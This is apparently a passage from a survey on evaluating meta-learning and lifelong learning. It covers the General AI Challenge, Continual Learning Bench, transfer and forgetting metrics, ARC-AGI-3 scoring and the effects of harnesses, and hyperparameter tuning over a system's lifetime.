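GoodAI, a company in Prague, adapted CommAI for a public competition. Rosa (2017), in *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, offered $50,000 in prizes for "gradual learning", which he described as combining abilities including meta-learning, lifelong learning and transfer. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, wrote that their definition "transcends the boundaries of meta-learning".

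In the challenge, a "task" is a distribution of problems and an "instance" is one problem drawn from it. For example, the task might be to discover which symbol earns a reward, with a different symbol in each instance. An agent has to learn at three levels:

- **Solving an instance:** It tries symbols until one earns a reward, then keeps using it.
- **Finding a strategy across instances:** It learns to try each symbol once and repeat whichever one works, so later instances take fewer steps.
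- **Adapting to a new task:** It reuses this strategy when, say, the correct symbol starts to depend on the symbol it has just received.

An RL² agent learns at the first two levels. The third level is forward transfer from one distribution to another, which ordinary meta-learning does not test. The claim to go beyond meta-learning is therefore reasonable if meta-learning means training and testing on a single distribution. But under Thrun and Pratt's definition, improvement at the third level could also count as learning to learn.

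At each step, the agent receives one byte and a reward of −1, 0 or 1. It gets no signal when the instance or task changes, and it cannot choose to revisit an old task.

Feyereisl and colleagues expressed their conditions for gradual learning in simulation steps. Let N(agent, task) be the number of steps an agent needs to solve a task. Let α be the agent at the start, α₁₂ the same agent after tasks 1 and 2, and α₁₂₃ the agent after all three. The conditions are

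Transfer: N(α₁₂, task 3) < N(α, task 3)

Retention: N(α₁₂₃, task 2) ≤ c × N(α₁₂, task 2)

where c is a constant that depends on the agent. Suppose task 3 takes 50,000 steps from the start but 20,000 after the first two tasks. The agent passes the transfer condition. Suppose also that task 2 takes 1,000 steps to solve again just after the agent has learned it, and 1,500 after the agent has learned task 3. It passes the retention condition if c is 2 but fails if c is 1.2.

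The transfer condition compares an agent with itself, as Dey and colleagues recommend, so an agent can't pass on general ability alone. But an improvement of one step is enough to pass, and the agent could achieve that just by getting used to the byte format. Feyereisl and colleagues acknowledge that passing does not guarantee that gradual learning has occurred. The retention condition measures how fast the agent solves an old task again, so an agent that forgot the task but relearned it quickly could pass. Because c has no fixed value, the condition also sets no common standard for different agents.

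The main prize depended on a simpler measure, the total number of steps an agent needed to finish the curriculum. This total can't show that either condition was met, because it doesn't compare the agent with a fresh one or compare its speed on an old task before and after learning a new one.

### Curricula as samples from a distribution

Feyereisl and colleagues argued that an evaluator can't test gradual learning properly on the curriculum an agent trained on, because the agent might have learned that particular sequence without learning how to handle sequences in general. They therefore treated curricula as draws from a distribution, with one for training and another for evaluation. Son and colleagues' meta-continual learning has the same structure, in which each episode is a whole sequence of tasks.

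GoodAI provided only one public curriculum, which is very little to learn a distribution from. Feyereisl and colleagues admitted that one might not be enough and suggested that competitors might have to write their own. GoodAI made the evaluation curriculum by modifying and extending the public one, so it was not an independent draw.

It is also hard to say what makes one task more complex than another. Feyereisl and colleagues proposed using statistical complexity, a measure from physics of how much information a process has to store. A sequence that repeats one symbol needs 0 bits, one that alternates between two symbols needs 1 bit, and one that cycles through four needs 2 bits. But difficulty also depends on the learner, which this measure does not take into account. In the comments on Rosa's announcement, Martin Poliak of GoodAI reported that people found some advanced tasks easier than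 the early ones because of what they already knew. Tasks that get gradually harder for an agent with no prior knowledge may not do so for a person or a pretrained model.

### None of the agents finished

The Gradual Learning Round ran from February to August 2017. *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reports that more than 500 people from 56 countries registered, but that GoodAI received only 13 submissions, eight of which were working agents.

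GoodAI's *Gradual learning* describes an evaluation in which the company kept the curriculum secret and used a scrambler to change the symbols, so that agents could not rely on familiar ones. The best agent completed close to 25% of the tasks. GoodAI did not award the main prize, but it divided $7,000 among four entrants for their ideas.

The result is weak evidence about gradual learning, because some agents spent their entire 24 hours on the first task. An agent that never reaches a second task cannot show transfer or forgetting. The rules of the General AI Challenge made it likely that agents would get stuck. In its code, an agent passed an instance of a task by giving ten correct answers in a row by default, and a single mistake reset the count. An agent that ran out of time got a new instance of the same task, and it could not move on until it had solved enough instances.

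GoodAI listed several changes for future rounds:

- It would give agents more time on each instance, because some early tasks switched too soon.
- It would limit the interface to printable characters, since the full set of 256 byte values had caused needless technical trouble.
- It was considering evaluation in stages, so that only agents that reached a threshold task would get the full 24 hours.
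- It was considering a leaderboard with automatic scoring, and new tests on people with the scrambler turned on.
- It would use only objective scores in programming rounds, because the jury had found it hard to judge ideas from limited information.

Evaluating in stages would save computing time but give no evidence about agents that get stuck. To get that evidence, the curriculum would have to move every agent on after a fixed number of steps and record any failure. GoodAI planned to repeat the round in 2018 and kept the unsolved tasks secret for it. GoodAI's *Round results* lists a 2018 round on the dangers of an AI race, but no second round on gradual learning.

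### Tasks that leave something to learn

Asawa and colleagues set three criteria for admitting a task to Continual Learning Bench, which tests systems built on language models. One of its tasks is to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews with as few exploratory queries as possible. The database has abbreviated column names and stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products.

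- **Headroom:** A system's initial score must be well below the maximum, and general training must not supply what is missing. No model can know in advance that this database stores some prices in cents.
- **Shared hidden structure:** The problems must have something in common that the system can discover and use. All the questions about electronics depend on the same price format.
- **Earlier problems that inform later ones:** The environment must provide feedback from which the system can learn. A query that returns a price of 1999 for a cheap cable is a strong clue.

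The database changes halfway through the questions, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. This tests whether the system can replace outdated knowledge as well as add new knowledge.

A sequence of questions from existing benchmarks normally fails all three criteria. Benchmark designers choose varied, independent questions, so answering one about chemistry doesn't help a model answer the next one about history. A strong model may also answer most of them correctly from the start. If it scores the same with carried state as with resets, we can't infer anything about its ability to learn, because there was nothing to learn from one question to the next.

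Existing questions can still be useful if an evaluator selects ones that have something in common. Asawa and colleagues built their programming task from SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software bugs. They chose 19 bugs from two projects, taking each project's bugs from a limited period, so that knowledge of the project's files and tests would help with later bugs.

### When a model may already know the task

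The programming task also shows that headroom is hard to guarantee. Both projects are public, so a language model may have learned their layout in pretraining. A system that gains little from experience on this task may be a poor learner, or it may have learned the code beforehand.

In a standard meta-learning test, researchers know that the meta-test tasks are new because they also chose the meta-training tasks. Outside evaluators of a large language model rarely have a full record of what it trained on. For this reason, CommAI-mini is a worse test now than it was in 2017, when Baroni and colleagues conjectured that no existing method could solve it without an astronomical number of training examples. Today's language models have trained on an enormous amount of text and have already learned what "or" and "not" mean before the test begins. They might solve every task without providing any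 evidence that they can learn from one task to the next.

Public test code is a more direct problem because it can reveal a task's rule. Frank Buss, a programmer, commented under Rosa's announcement that he couldn't solve the simplest GoodAI task by hand, but that the rule was immediately clear from the Python code. A model pretrained on the code would have the same advantage.

Keeping the test secret prevents this kind of leak, which is why ARC Prize (2026) uses hidden games in ARC-AGI-3. But even if the particular games are new to a model, it may have learned about thousands of similar ones, so a high score doesn't prove that it learned the necessary skills during the test.

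New facts are usually easier to create than new skills. An evaluator can randomly generate a database layout, a set of button functions or an opponent's habits just before the test. The model may know all about databases, but it still has to discover how this one works. The evaluator can then be sure that the facts are new, although this supports a narrower conclusion than a wholly new task would.

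A version of a task with scrambled symbols can help show how much a system relies on familiar material. GoodAI ran its agents with and without the scrambler to compare them in this way. A large drop in performance suggests that the system depends on the original symbols, but GoodAI found that scrambling can also make a task harder to learn. Giving a reset copy of the system a correct description of the scrambled rules would help distinguish these explanations. If the copy then does well, the system can use the rules once it has them but has trouble discovering them.

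## Measuring adaptation, improvement across tasks and retention

After choosing and ordering the tasks, an evaluator has to decide what to compute from the scores. Some measures describe how well or how quickly a system learns a new task. Others describe how much the system benefited from earlier tasks or how much of them it still remembers. A system that has learned nothing can score well on several standard measures.

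### Average score on held-out tasks

Meta-learning papers usually report the average score on held-out tasks after the system has learned from each support set:

average score = (1/n) Σᵢ score(A(θ₀, Sᵢ; ω), Qᵢ), for held-out tasks i = 1 to n

As before, A(θ₀, Sᵢ; ω) is the state the system reaches after learning from support set Sᵢ. The average score after adaptation estimates how well the system will do on another task from the same distribution, given the same amount of data. It doesn't show how much the system learned from the support set. A program that goes from naming 85% of Georgian letters to 88% scores higher than one that goes from 10% to 80%, even though it improved much less. Reporting the score before adaptation as well shows the improvement.

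The average can also look more precise than it is. Suppose a program scores 90% on 10,000 drawings from ten alphabets, and its accuracy varies between alphabets with a standard deviation of 8 points. Treating the drawings as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 points. But the average is meant to predict accuracy on a new alphabet, and with only ten alphabets the standard error is about 2.5 points.

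### The adaptation curve

An adaptation curve shows the same average at several amounts of experience:

C(m) = average query score after m examples per class

The curve shows how fast a system learns and where it levels off. The figures below are for two imaginary programs.

| Drawings per letter | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 60% | 70% | 75% | 76% |
| Program B | 10% | 45% | 75% | 92% |

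A test with five drawings per letter would show no difference between A and B, even though A is better with one drawing and B is better with 20. The area under the curve, a common summary, combines A's head start and B's faster learning into a single number.

Averaging can also change a curve's shape. If a system learns every alphabet in one sudden jump, but after a different number of drawings each time, the average rises smoothly and suggests gradual learning that didn't happen on any alphabet. Some evaluators instead report how many examples a system needs to reach a threshold, such as 80%. They then have to decide how to count tasks on which the system never reaches the threshold. Leaving those tasks out makes a system that fails the hard ones appear to learn faster than it does.

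The choice of horizontal axis also matters, because experience, computing time and gradient steps are different resources, and a system may use only one of them efficiently. MAML looked much better than a pretrained network after five gradient steps, but not when each network used the adaptation method that suited it.

### Transfer and forgetting in one matrix

When a system learns a sequence of tasks, an evaluator can test it on every task after each stage of training. Let R(k, j) be its accuracy on task j after it has learned the first k tasks. Suppose a program learns to give the sound of each letter in Greek, then Coptic, then Cyrillic. The alphabets share many letters, so knowing one helps with the others, but the same shape can stand for different sounds, as with H, which is a vowel in Greek and an "n" in Cyrillic.

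| Alphabets learned so far | Greek | Coptic | Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Greek | 80% | 45% | 25% |
| Greek, Coptic | 84% | 88% | 25% |
| Greek, Coptic, Cyrillic | 62% | 78% | 85% |
| Only this alphabet, after a reset | 80% | 82% | 87% |

With T tasks, and writing R*(j) for the reset copy's score in the bottom row, the usual measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Question | Here |
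|---|---|---|---|
| Final average | Mean of R(T, j) over all tasks | How good is the system at the end? | 75% |
| Backward transfer | Mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over all tasks but the last | Did later tasks help or harm earlier ones? | −14 points |
| Forgetting | Mean of [highest earlier score on j] − R(T, j) over all tasks but the last | How far has the system fallen from its best? | 16 points |
| Forward transfer before learning | Mean of R(j − 1, j) − R(0, j) over all tasks but the first | Does the system start a new task with an advantage? | 30 points |
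| Forward transfer after learning | Mean of R(j, j) − R*(j) over all tasks but the first | Does it learn a new task better than a reset copy? | 2 points |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato popularised this kind of matrix in their 2017 paper introducing GEM. Forgetting is slightly larger than the backward loss here because learning Coptic raised the Greek score from 80% to 84% before Cyrillic lowered it.

The two kinds of forward transfer can have opposite signs. Before any Cyrillic training, the program scores 20 points above its untrained level on Cyrillic. After training, it scores 2 points below a reset copy, which could be an early sign of lost plasticity. The average of 2 points hides this loss because it includes a 6-point benefit on Coptic. Average backward transfer can likewise hide a severe drop on one old task if another improves enough.

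Forgetting is the easiest of these measures to misread, because a program that learns little can forget only a little. A program that reaches 15% accuracy on each alphabet and then falls to 5% has a forgetting score of only 10 points, compared with 16 for the program in the table. A forgetting score should therefore be reported with R(j, j), the accuracy just after learning each task.

### Forgetting that happens between tests

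The matrix contains only scores from the end of each stage. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2023), De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested networks throughout training and found that accuracy on old tasks often dropped sharply when a new task began, then largely recovered. They call this the stability gap. It occurred even in networks that replayed old examples.

Replay doesn't prevent the drop, because the network already fits its stored examples when the new task begins. They produce almost no gradient, so the new task dominates the first updates. The stored examples begin to pull the weights back only after those updates have worsened performance on the earlier tasks.

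Suppose Greek accuracy is 84% when Cyrillic training starts, drops to 40% within a few dozen steps and recovers to 80% by the end. The matrix would show a loss of 4 points. To catch the drop, an evaluator can record the lowest accuracy on each old task since the system learned it:

worst-case retention = mean over old tasks j of the minimum accuracy on j at any test after learning j

A temporary drop in performance matters most when people use a system while it is still training. If its developers release a new version only after each training stage, users never experience the drop. The minimum score also exaggerates forgetting when each test is small, because the lowest of many noisy scores will be low partly by chance.

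### Gain and the room for improvement

A matrix is expensive, and it suits tasks that an evaluator can test again at any time. For an agent working through a series of problems, gain is often more practical. On problem t it is

gₜ = rₜ(carried state) − rₜ(reset)

where r is the score. The same system faces the same problem in both conditions, so a hard problem lowers both scores and a strong model gets no credit for what it could already do.

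Gain alone makes it hard to compare systems that start at different levels, because a system that already scores 90% can't gain 40 points. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide average gain by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (r̄(carried state) − r̄(reset)) / (r_max − r̄(reset))

where r̄ is an average over all the problems and r_max is the highest average possible. Education researchers had already used this measure for physics classes.

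A system that rises from 20% to 60% and one that rises from 80% to 90% both have a normalised gain of 50%. The measure becomes unstable near the top of the scale, where a rise from 98% to 99% is also a gain of 50%, but a fall from 98% to 96% is a gain of −100%.

### Continual Learning Bench

Continual Learning Bench uses gain to test language-model agents in six domains. To be included, a task sequence must contain something that the system can learn only from the sequence itself. Two or three experts in each domain checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

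| Domain | Problems | What earlier problems can teach | Score on each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the relevant code and tests are | Higher for a fix in fewer steps, 0 for a failed fix |
| Databases | 40 questions | Column names and data formats | Higher for fewer exploratory queries, 0 for a wrong answer |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans of one frequency band | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Overlap between reported and true occupied frequencies |
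| Disease | 20 patient datasets from five studies | Which traits predict survival | Improvement over giving every group the study's average |
| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture shop | Growth rates and the effect of price | 1 minus total error as a share of total sales |
| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed strategy | Profit |

In radio monitoring, for example, a transmitter may broadcast for many scans and then go silent. A system can then report the transmitter only if it remembers the earlier scans.

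Asawa and colleagues compared 12 pairings of a model with a method for retaining experience. Plain context keeps the whole history in the model's input. With the notepad method, the model maintains its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, and ACE maintains a playbook. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that keep one long conversation and condense it as it grows.

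The table gives normalised gain and normalised reward. Reward uses the same kind of formula as gain, but replaces each system's own reset score with GPT-5.4's, so a negative reward means a system did worse than GPT-5.4 did with no memory. Cost is the average for one full run through all six domains.

| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.4 |
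| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.6 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.5 |
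| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% | 9.4% | $13.3 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.2 |

The best system used its experience to close about a quarter of the gap between its reset score and the maximum. Larger models did not always learn more. With plain context, Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Gemini 3 Flash.

The average also hides large differences between domains. Claude Code scored 0.21 per database question when reset and 0.55 with carried state, a normalised gain of 43.6%. In the disease domain, almost no system learned much. This domain gives no score between problems, so a system has to notice for itself that evidence from one study applies to the next. One agent reached its fifteenth dataset with relevant information from earlier studies, but decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups didn't apply to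 it and submitted the same three survival figures for all of them.

A system can also have a high gain and still perform poorly. In the disease domain, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of any system but the lowest score, because its reset score was too poor for the gain to make up the difference.

All these models came out between December 2025 and April 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026. Comparisons that test different ways of keeping experience with the same model may stay valid for longer.

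### Plain context against dedicated memory

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms systems dedicated to managing memory. The evidence is strongest for Sonnet 4.6, where plain context gained 25.4% and the notepad 18.2%, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. With GPT-5.4, plain context gained more than twice as much as ACE or the notepad, and ACE cost over three times as much to run.

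But Mem0 matched plain context on gain with GPT-5.4, and the amount by which its reward was lower was within the margin of error. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than plain context. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that adding a memory system often fails to help and can do harm.

The clearest example of harm is in poker. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it was reset after each hand, but only 115 with a notepad. A player who writes down a wrong lesson from a few hands may keep applying it for a long time.

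The benchmark's short sequences favour simply keeping the whole history in context. No sequence has more than 120 problems, whereas memory systems are meant for histories too long to keep in full. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments may last much longer. They also tested no method that updates a model's weights, so the benchmark can't yet show whether storing notes works better than updating weights.

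Small differences in gain also deserve caution because the benchmark takes each reset score from a single run, whereas it averages five runs with carried state for every system except Codex. The published error margins for gain in each domain are the same as those for reward, so they leave out any chance variation in the reset score. That variation could be large. Across the five systems that used GPT-5.4, the reset score in poker ranged from 64.5 to 141.9 big blinds, although none of them had any memories. Differences in how the systems prompt the model may explain part of this range, but repeated reset runs would be needed to tell.

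### Splitting gain into stability and plasticity

Two systems can have the same gain even if one gets it by remembering old lessons and the other by learning new ones quickly. To separate the two abilities, Asawa and colleagues look at what happens when conditions change, such as when a new poker opponent arrives. On the first problem after a change, the system has nothing recent to rely on, so they treat gain on that problem as a measure of stability and gain on the remaining problems as a measure of plasticity.

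Let B be the set of first problems and f the fraction of all problems that are in B. Then

stability = f × (r̄_B(carried state) − r̄_B(reset)) / (r_max − r̄(reset))

The formula for plasticity is the same, except that the remaining problems replace B and 1 − f replaces f. The two terms add up to the normalised gain.

Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable learning. Plain context and Claude Code were more plastic. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with plain context, had almost no stability, which Asawa and colleagues interpret as a loss of information when conditions change. In one of their sales examples, an agent flattened its five-year forecast for a bed frame in response to a single round of feedback. A round later, it decided it had predicted too little and forecast growth of about 16% a year.

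However, the stability term is a weak test of retention. In poker, only five of the 120 hands are the first of a stage, and the very first can't benefit from experience. When the aggressive opponent returns at hand 96, the agent can't know who it is playing. It may need several hands to recognise the opponent and bring back the right strategy, and the formula then counts the benefit as plasticity. Comparing the whole returning stage with the agent's first meeting with that opponent would be more informative, as long as the evaluator subtracts the reset score on each set of hands.

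### ARC-AGI-3's efficiency score

Continual Learning Bench measures what a system carries from one problem to the next, while ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns a single unfamiliar game. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, with no instructions or stated goal. An easy opening level introduces the game, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

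The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the score. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, then

level score = (h / a)²

If a person needs 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The Foundation squares the ratio because it considers half marks too generous for a system that takes twice as many actions as a person. An unfinished level scores zero, and the extra credit for beating people is capped. Ten members of the public try each game, and h is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished the level.

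Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

A low score can have different causes. An agent that finishes all five levels but takes three times as many actions as a person scores 11%. An agent that matches people on the first two levels but never finishes the third scores 3/15, or 20%, although it learned much less of the game. The number of levels completed distinguishes these cases.

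The score counts only moves in the game, so reasoning between moves does not lower it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort with the same standard software. Maximum effort also lowered the total cost, from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves. The score therefore measures how well a system uses experience but is a poor measure of how much computing it needs.

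### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Continual Learning Bench also tested, scored 0.2% and 0.4%. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record 30.2%. By December, several models had scored close to the maximum.

The table combines ARC Prize's list of results with the scores ARC Prize announced on December 4. Both columns cover the same models, but the software around the models, often called a harness, differs.

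| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward during a game. For the two OpenAI models and Gemini 4 Argon, the higher score comes from a "provider adapter". For GPT-6 Astra, the adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The ranking changes with the harness, as Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under the standard one but trails it on best scores.

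OpenAI had noticed the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had finished more than the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Much of its apparent inability to learn came from losing information between moves.

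The standard harness gives every model the same rules, while the adapter is closer to how a developer might deploy the model. An evaluator has to say which setup a score comes from. With the adapter, the best scores are now so close to 100% that ARC-AGI-3 can barely separate the leading models.

### Notes, programs and plain text

Other ARC-AGI-3 results complicate the finding that plain context beats dedicated memory. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a game's rules as a program instead of prose. The software checks the program against everything the agent has seen, uses it to plan moves and stops a plan as soon as a prediction fails. On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, where it could keep notes and run code, and 99.2% with Schema.

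Memory format accounts for only part of this improvement. With Claude Opus 4.8, the full system scored 72.9% on the ten hardest games. The score fell to 58.8% when prose replaced the program, to 59.2% without the planning tools, and to 52.4% without the check on each move. A program is useful largely because an agent can test it and search with it.

The public games are also a weak basis for general claims, since anyone designing a harness can study them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Zeng and colleagues have some evidence that Schema is less specialised. It raised GPT-6 Astra's wins at medium effort from 11 to 19 out of 21 games on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. Schema cost more than the basic harness on early levels and less on levels 9 to 14, as expected if the agent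 was reusing rules it had already worked out.

An agent can also do well on unseen games while storing what it learns in ordinary files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran an open model offline on a single graphics processor. Its agents recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and did not train any weights on the test games. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so the score doesn't show how much the files contributed.

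These results are compatible with those from Continual Learning Bench, because written memory seems to help most when the agent can find out that a note is wrong. A game's rules are exact, and an agent can check a proposed rule against every move it has made. An agent forecasting furniture sales gets noisy feedback, and if it confidently records a conclusion from one bad year, that note may mislead it for several more.

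### Learning within a game and across games

ARC-AGI-3 has no reset condition within a game, so its score doesn't show how much a player gained from earlier levels. A strong player might finish level five efficiently because of what it learned on levels one to four, or because it would have understood level five anyway. To tell which, a second copy of the player could start directly on level five. The difference in the number of actions the two copies take on that level would measure how much the earlier levels helped.

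The score also doesn't show whether learning accumulates across games. A system could forget each game immediately after finishing it and still score 100%. Asawa and colleagues likewise describe ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of skill acquisition within an environment. They also distinguish their own benchmark from LifelongAgentBench and SkillLearnBench, because those tests organise their tasks around skills the designers defined in advance, such as particular database commands.

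ARC-AGI-3 would not be a good test of lifelong learning even if an agent could keep its notes from one game to the next. Its designers intended the games to be unlike one another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. The variety makes it harder to prepare for the hidden games, but it also removes much of the shared structure that a lifelong learner would need, so even a very good one might improve little from game to game.

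## Running the evaluation: a worked example and common misreadings

An evaluator needs several runs of the same tasks, some with resets and some without, to distinguish a meta-learner from a lifelong learner, because no single score can do so. The example below uses invented numbers to show what each run contributes.

### Three systems and five alphabets

System F is a network pretrained on ordinary images and fine-tuned on each new task. System M is a meta-trained network that carries nothing from one task to the next. System L is a lifelong learner that keeps its weights and a store of old examples. Each system learns five related alphabets. A step is one small batch of labelled drawings, and the score is the number of steps a system needs to name 80% of new drawings correctly, so lower is better. The evaluator stops any attempt that reaches 300 steps and records a failure, but none of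 these systems fails.

Each system learns the five alphabets twice, once with resets (the reset run) and once without (the carried run). After the fifth alphabet of the carried run, a copy of each system goes back to the first alphabet. Using a copy keeps this extra practice from affecting later tasks.

| | F | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset run, steps on each alphabet | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Carried run, alphabets 1 to 5 | 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100, 70, 50, 35, 25 |
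| Carried run, total | 530 | 100 | 280 |
| Return to alphabet 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 |

Suppose the evaluator had looked only at the fifth alphabet of the carried run. M needs 20 steps and L needs 25, so they look like the same kind of fast learner. Chance could easily explain the 5-step difference. If step counts vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, and the evaluator tests each system five times, the standard error of the difference is about 6 steps.

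The reset run distinguishes M from L. Without training on the first four alphabets, L needs 100 steps on the fifth, while M still needs 20. But F also needs 100 steps after a reset, so this run can't distinguish L from F. The carried run can, because L speeds up from one alphabet to the next while F slows down, which may be an early sign of lost plasticity.

The reset run also controls for later alphabets being easier. If L had needed only 40 steps on the fifth alphabet after a reset, its carried state would have saved 15 steps there instead of 75.

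When L returns to the first alphabet, it needs 5 steps, far fewer than the 25 it needed for its latest new alphabet, so it has probably kept something specific to the first alphabet. Its accuracy before the first step would show whether it still remembers the letters. If it already names 75% of them correctly, it does. If its accuracy is at chance, it has forgotten them but relearns them quickly.

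M's result is easier to misread. M has kept nothing and learns the alphabet again as if it were new, but it seems to have perfect retention because it needs 20 steps on both the first visit and the return. It would even pass the retention condition from the General AI Challenge with c = 1. F also needs as many steps on its return as on its first visit, but new alphabets now take it 115 steps, so it may have kept a little of the first alphabet.

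None of these runs explains why M is fast. Finding that out takes M's training history or the freezing and pretraining controls.

### How long the sequence should be

After five alphabets, M has used 100 steps in total and L has used 280. If L needs 10 steps for every later alphabet, the totals are equal after n alphabets when

280 + 10(n − 5) = 20n

which gives n = 23, with 460 steps each. Someone who needs a system for ten alphabets should choose M, and someone who needs it for fifty should choose L.

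That crossing point depends heavily on where L levels off. If L levels off at 15 steps per alphabet, it catches up at the 41st alphabet. At 19 steps, it catches up at the 185th, and at 20 or more, it never does. The five alphabets in the test are too few to distinguish these cases, so an evaluator who wants to recommend L for long use has to run a longer sequence.

### A run on unrelated tasks

L might get faster by adapting to the size of the images, the format for answers or the timing of feedback, without learning anything about alphabets. To check, the evaluator gives a fresh copy of L four unrelated tasks with the same interface, such as sorting photographs of leaves, and then the same fifth alphabet.

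Suppose this copy needs 85 steps on the alphabet. Practice with the interface and other general benefits then account for 15 of the 75 steps that L saved, and the other 60 depend on what the alphabets have in common. If the copy needed only 30 steps, almost all of L's improvement would have come from something other than alphabets.

Unrelated tasks can also do harm. If the copy needed 110 steps, the leaves would have slowed it down, and comparing 110 with 25 would exaggerate how much the related alphabets helped. It is therefore best to report the scores after a reset, after unrelated tasks and after related tasks.

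The control works only if the interface stays the same. The three unrelated domains in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* could not serve as a control because the answer format changes with every domain.

### Tuning on the whole sequence

Designers who tune a system's settings by running the whole test sequence many times act as its outer loop, so some of L's improvement from 100 steps to 25 may come from their tuning.

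Such tuning is standard practice in reinforcement learning. On Atari games, for example, designers test each combination of settings for 200 million frames and then report results over the same number of frames. DQN has more than 14 settings, and different choices can make it learn slowly and steadily or adapt quickly to every change.

*K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting an agent's designers try each combination of settings for only the first k per cent of the agent's lifetime, or kn/100 steps if the lifetime is n steps. The designers then fix the best combination and run the agent for its full lifetime.

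They tested DQN and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for controlling simulated robots, in four environments.

| Environment | Method | Lifetime | Each tuning trial | Result over the full lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching falling objects | DQN | 10 million steps | 100,000 steps (1%) | Good start, then collapse |
| Balancing a pole | DQN | 10 million steps | 100,000 steps (1%) | Good start, then collapse |
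| Jelly Bean World | DQN | 1.5 million steps | 300,000 steps (20%) | Better than default settings at first, then worse |
| Walking, then running | SAC | 1 million steps | 10,000 training steps (1%) | Learned walking faster than with default settings, but almost no running |

In the catching game, two parts of the agent's view swap places every 10,000 steps, so a tuning trial includes about 10 of the roughly 1,000 swaps in a lifetime. In Jelly Bean World, the agent collects items on an endless grid, and the rewards for some items switch between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps. The pole-balancing task never changes, so DQN's collapse there can't be due to a change of task.

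Short trials select settings that work early. In the catching game, the best learning rate was 0.001 in short trials but 0.0001 over the whole lifetime. In pole balancing, short trials led to choosing random actions 1% of the time instead of 10%. Learned optimisers have a similar problem with short practice runs, but there the chosen learning rates were too small, so an evaluator can't correct for a short trial by always adjusting the learning rate in the same direction.

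Methods for preserving plasticity often helped under restricted tuning, but none was best in every environment. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, worked consistently well in pole balancing. In Jelly Bean World, it did worse than plain DQN for part of the run. A penalty that kept the weights near their initial values worked best in Jelly Bean World but made SAC worse at walking and running.

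In the version of the paper published in 2025, all the algorithms did equally well when designers could tune over the whole lifetime, but those designed for continual learning outperformed the standard ones when designers could tune on only a fraction of it. Tuning over the whole lifetime had therefore hidden the difference that a test of lifelong learning is supposed to find.

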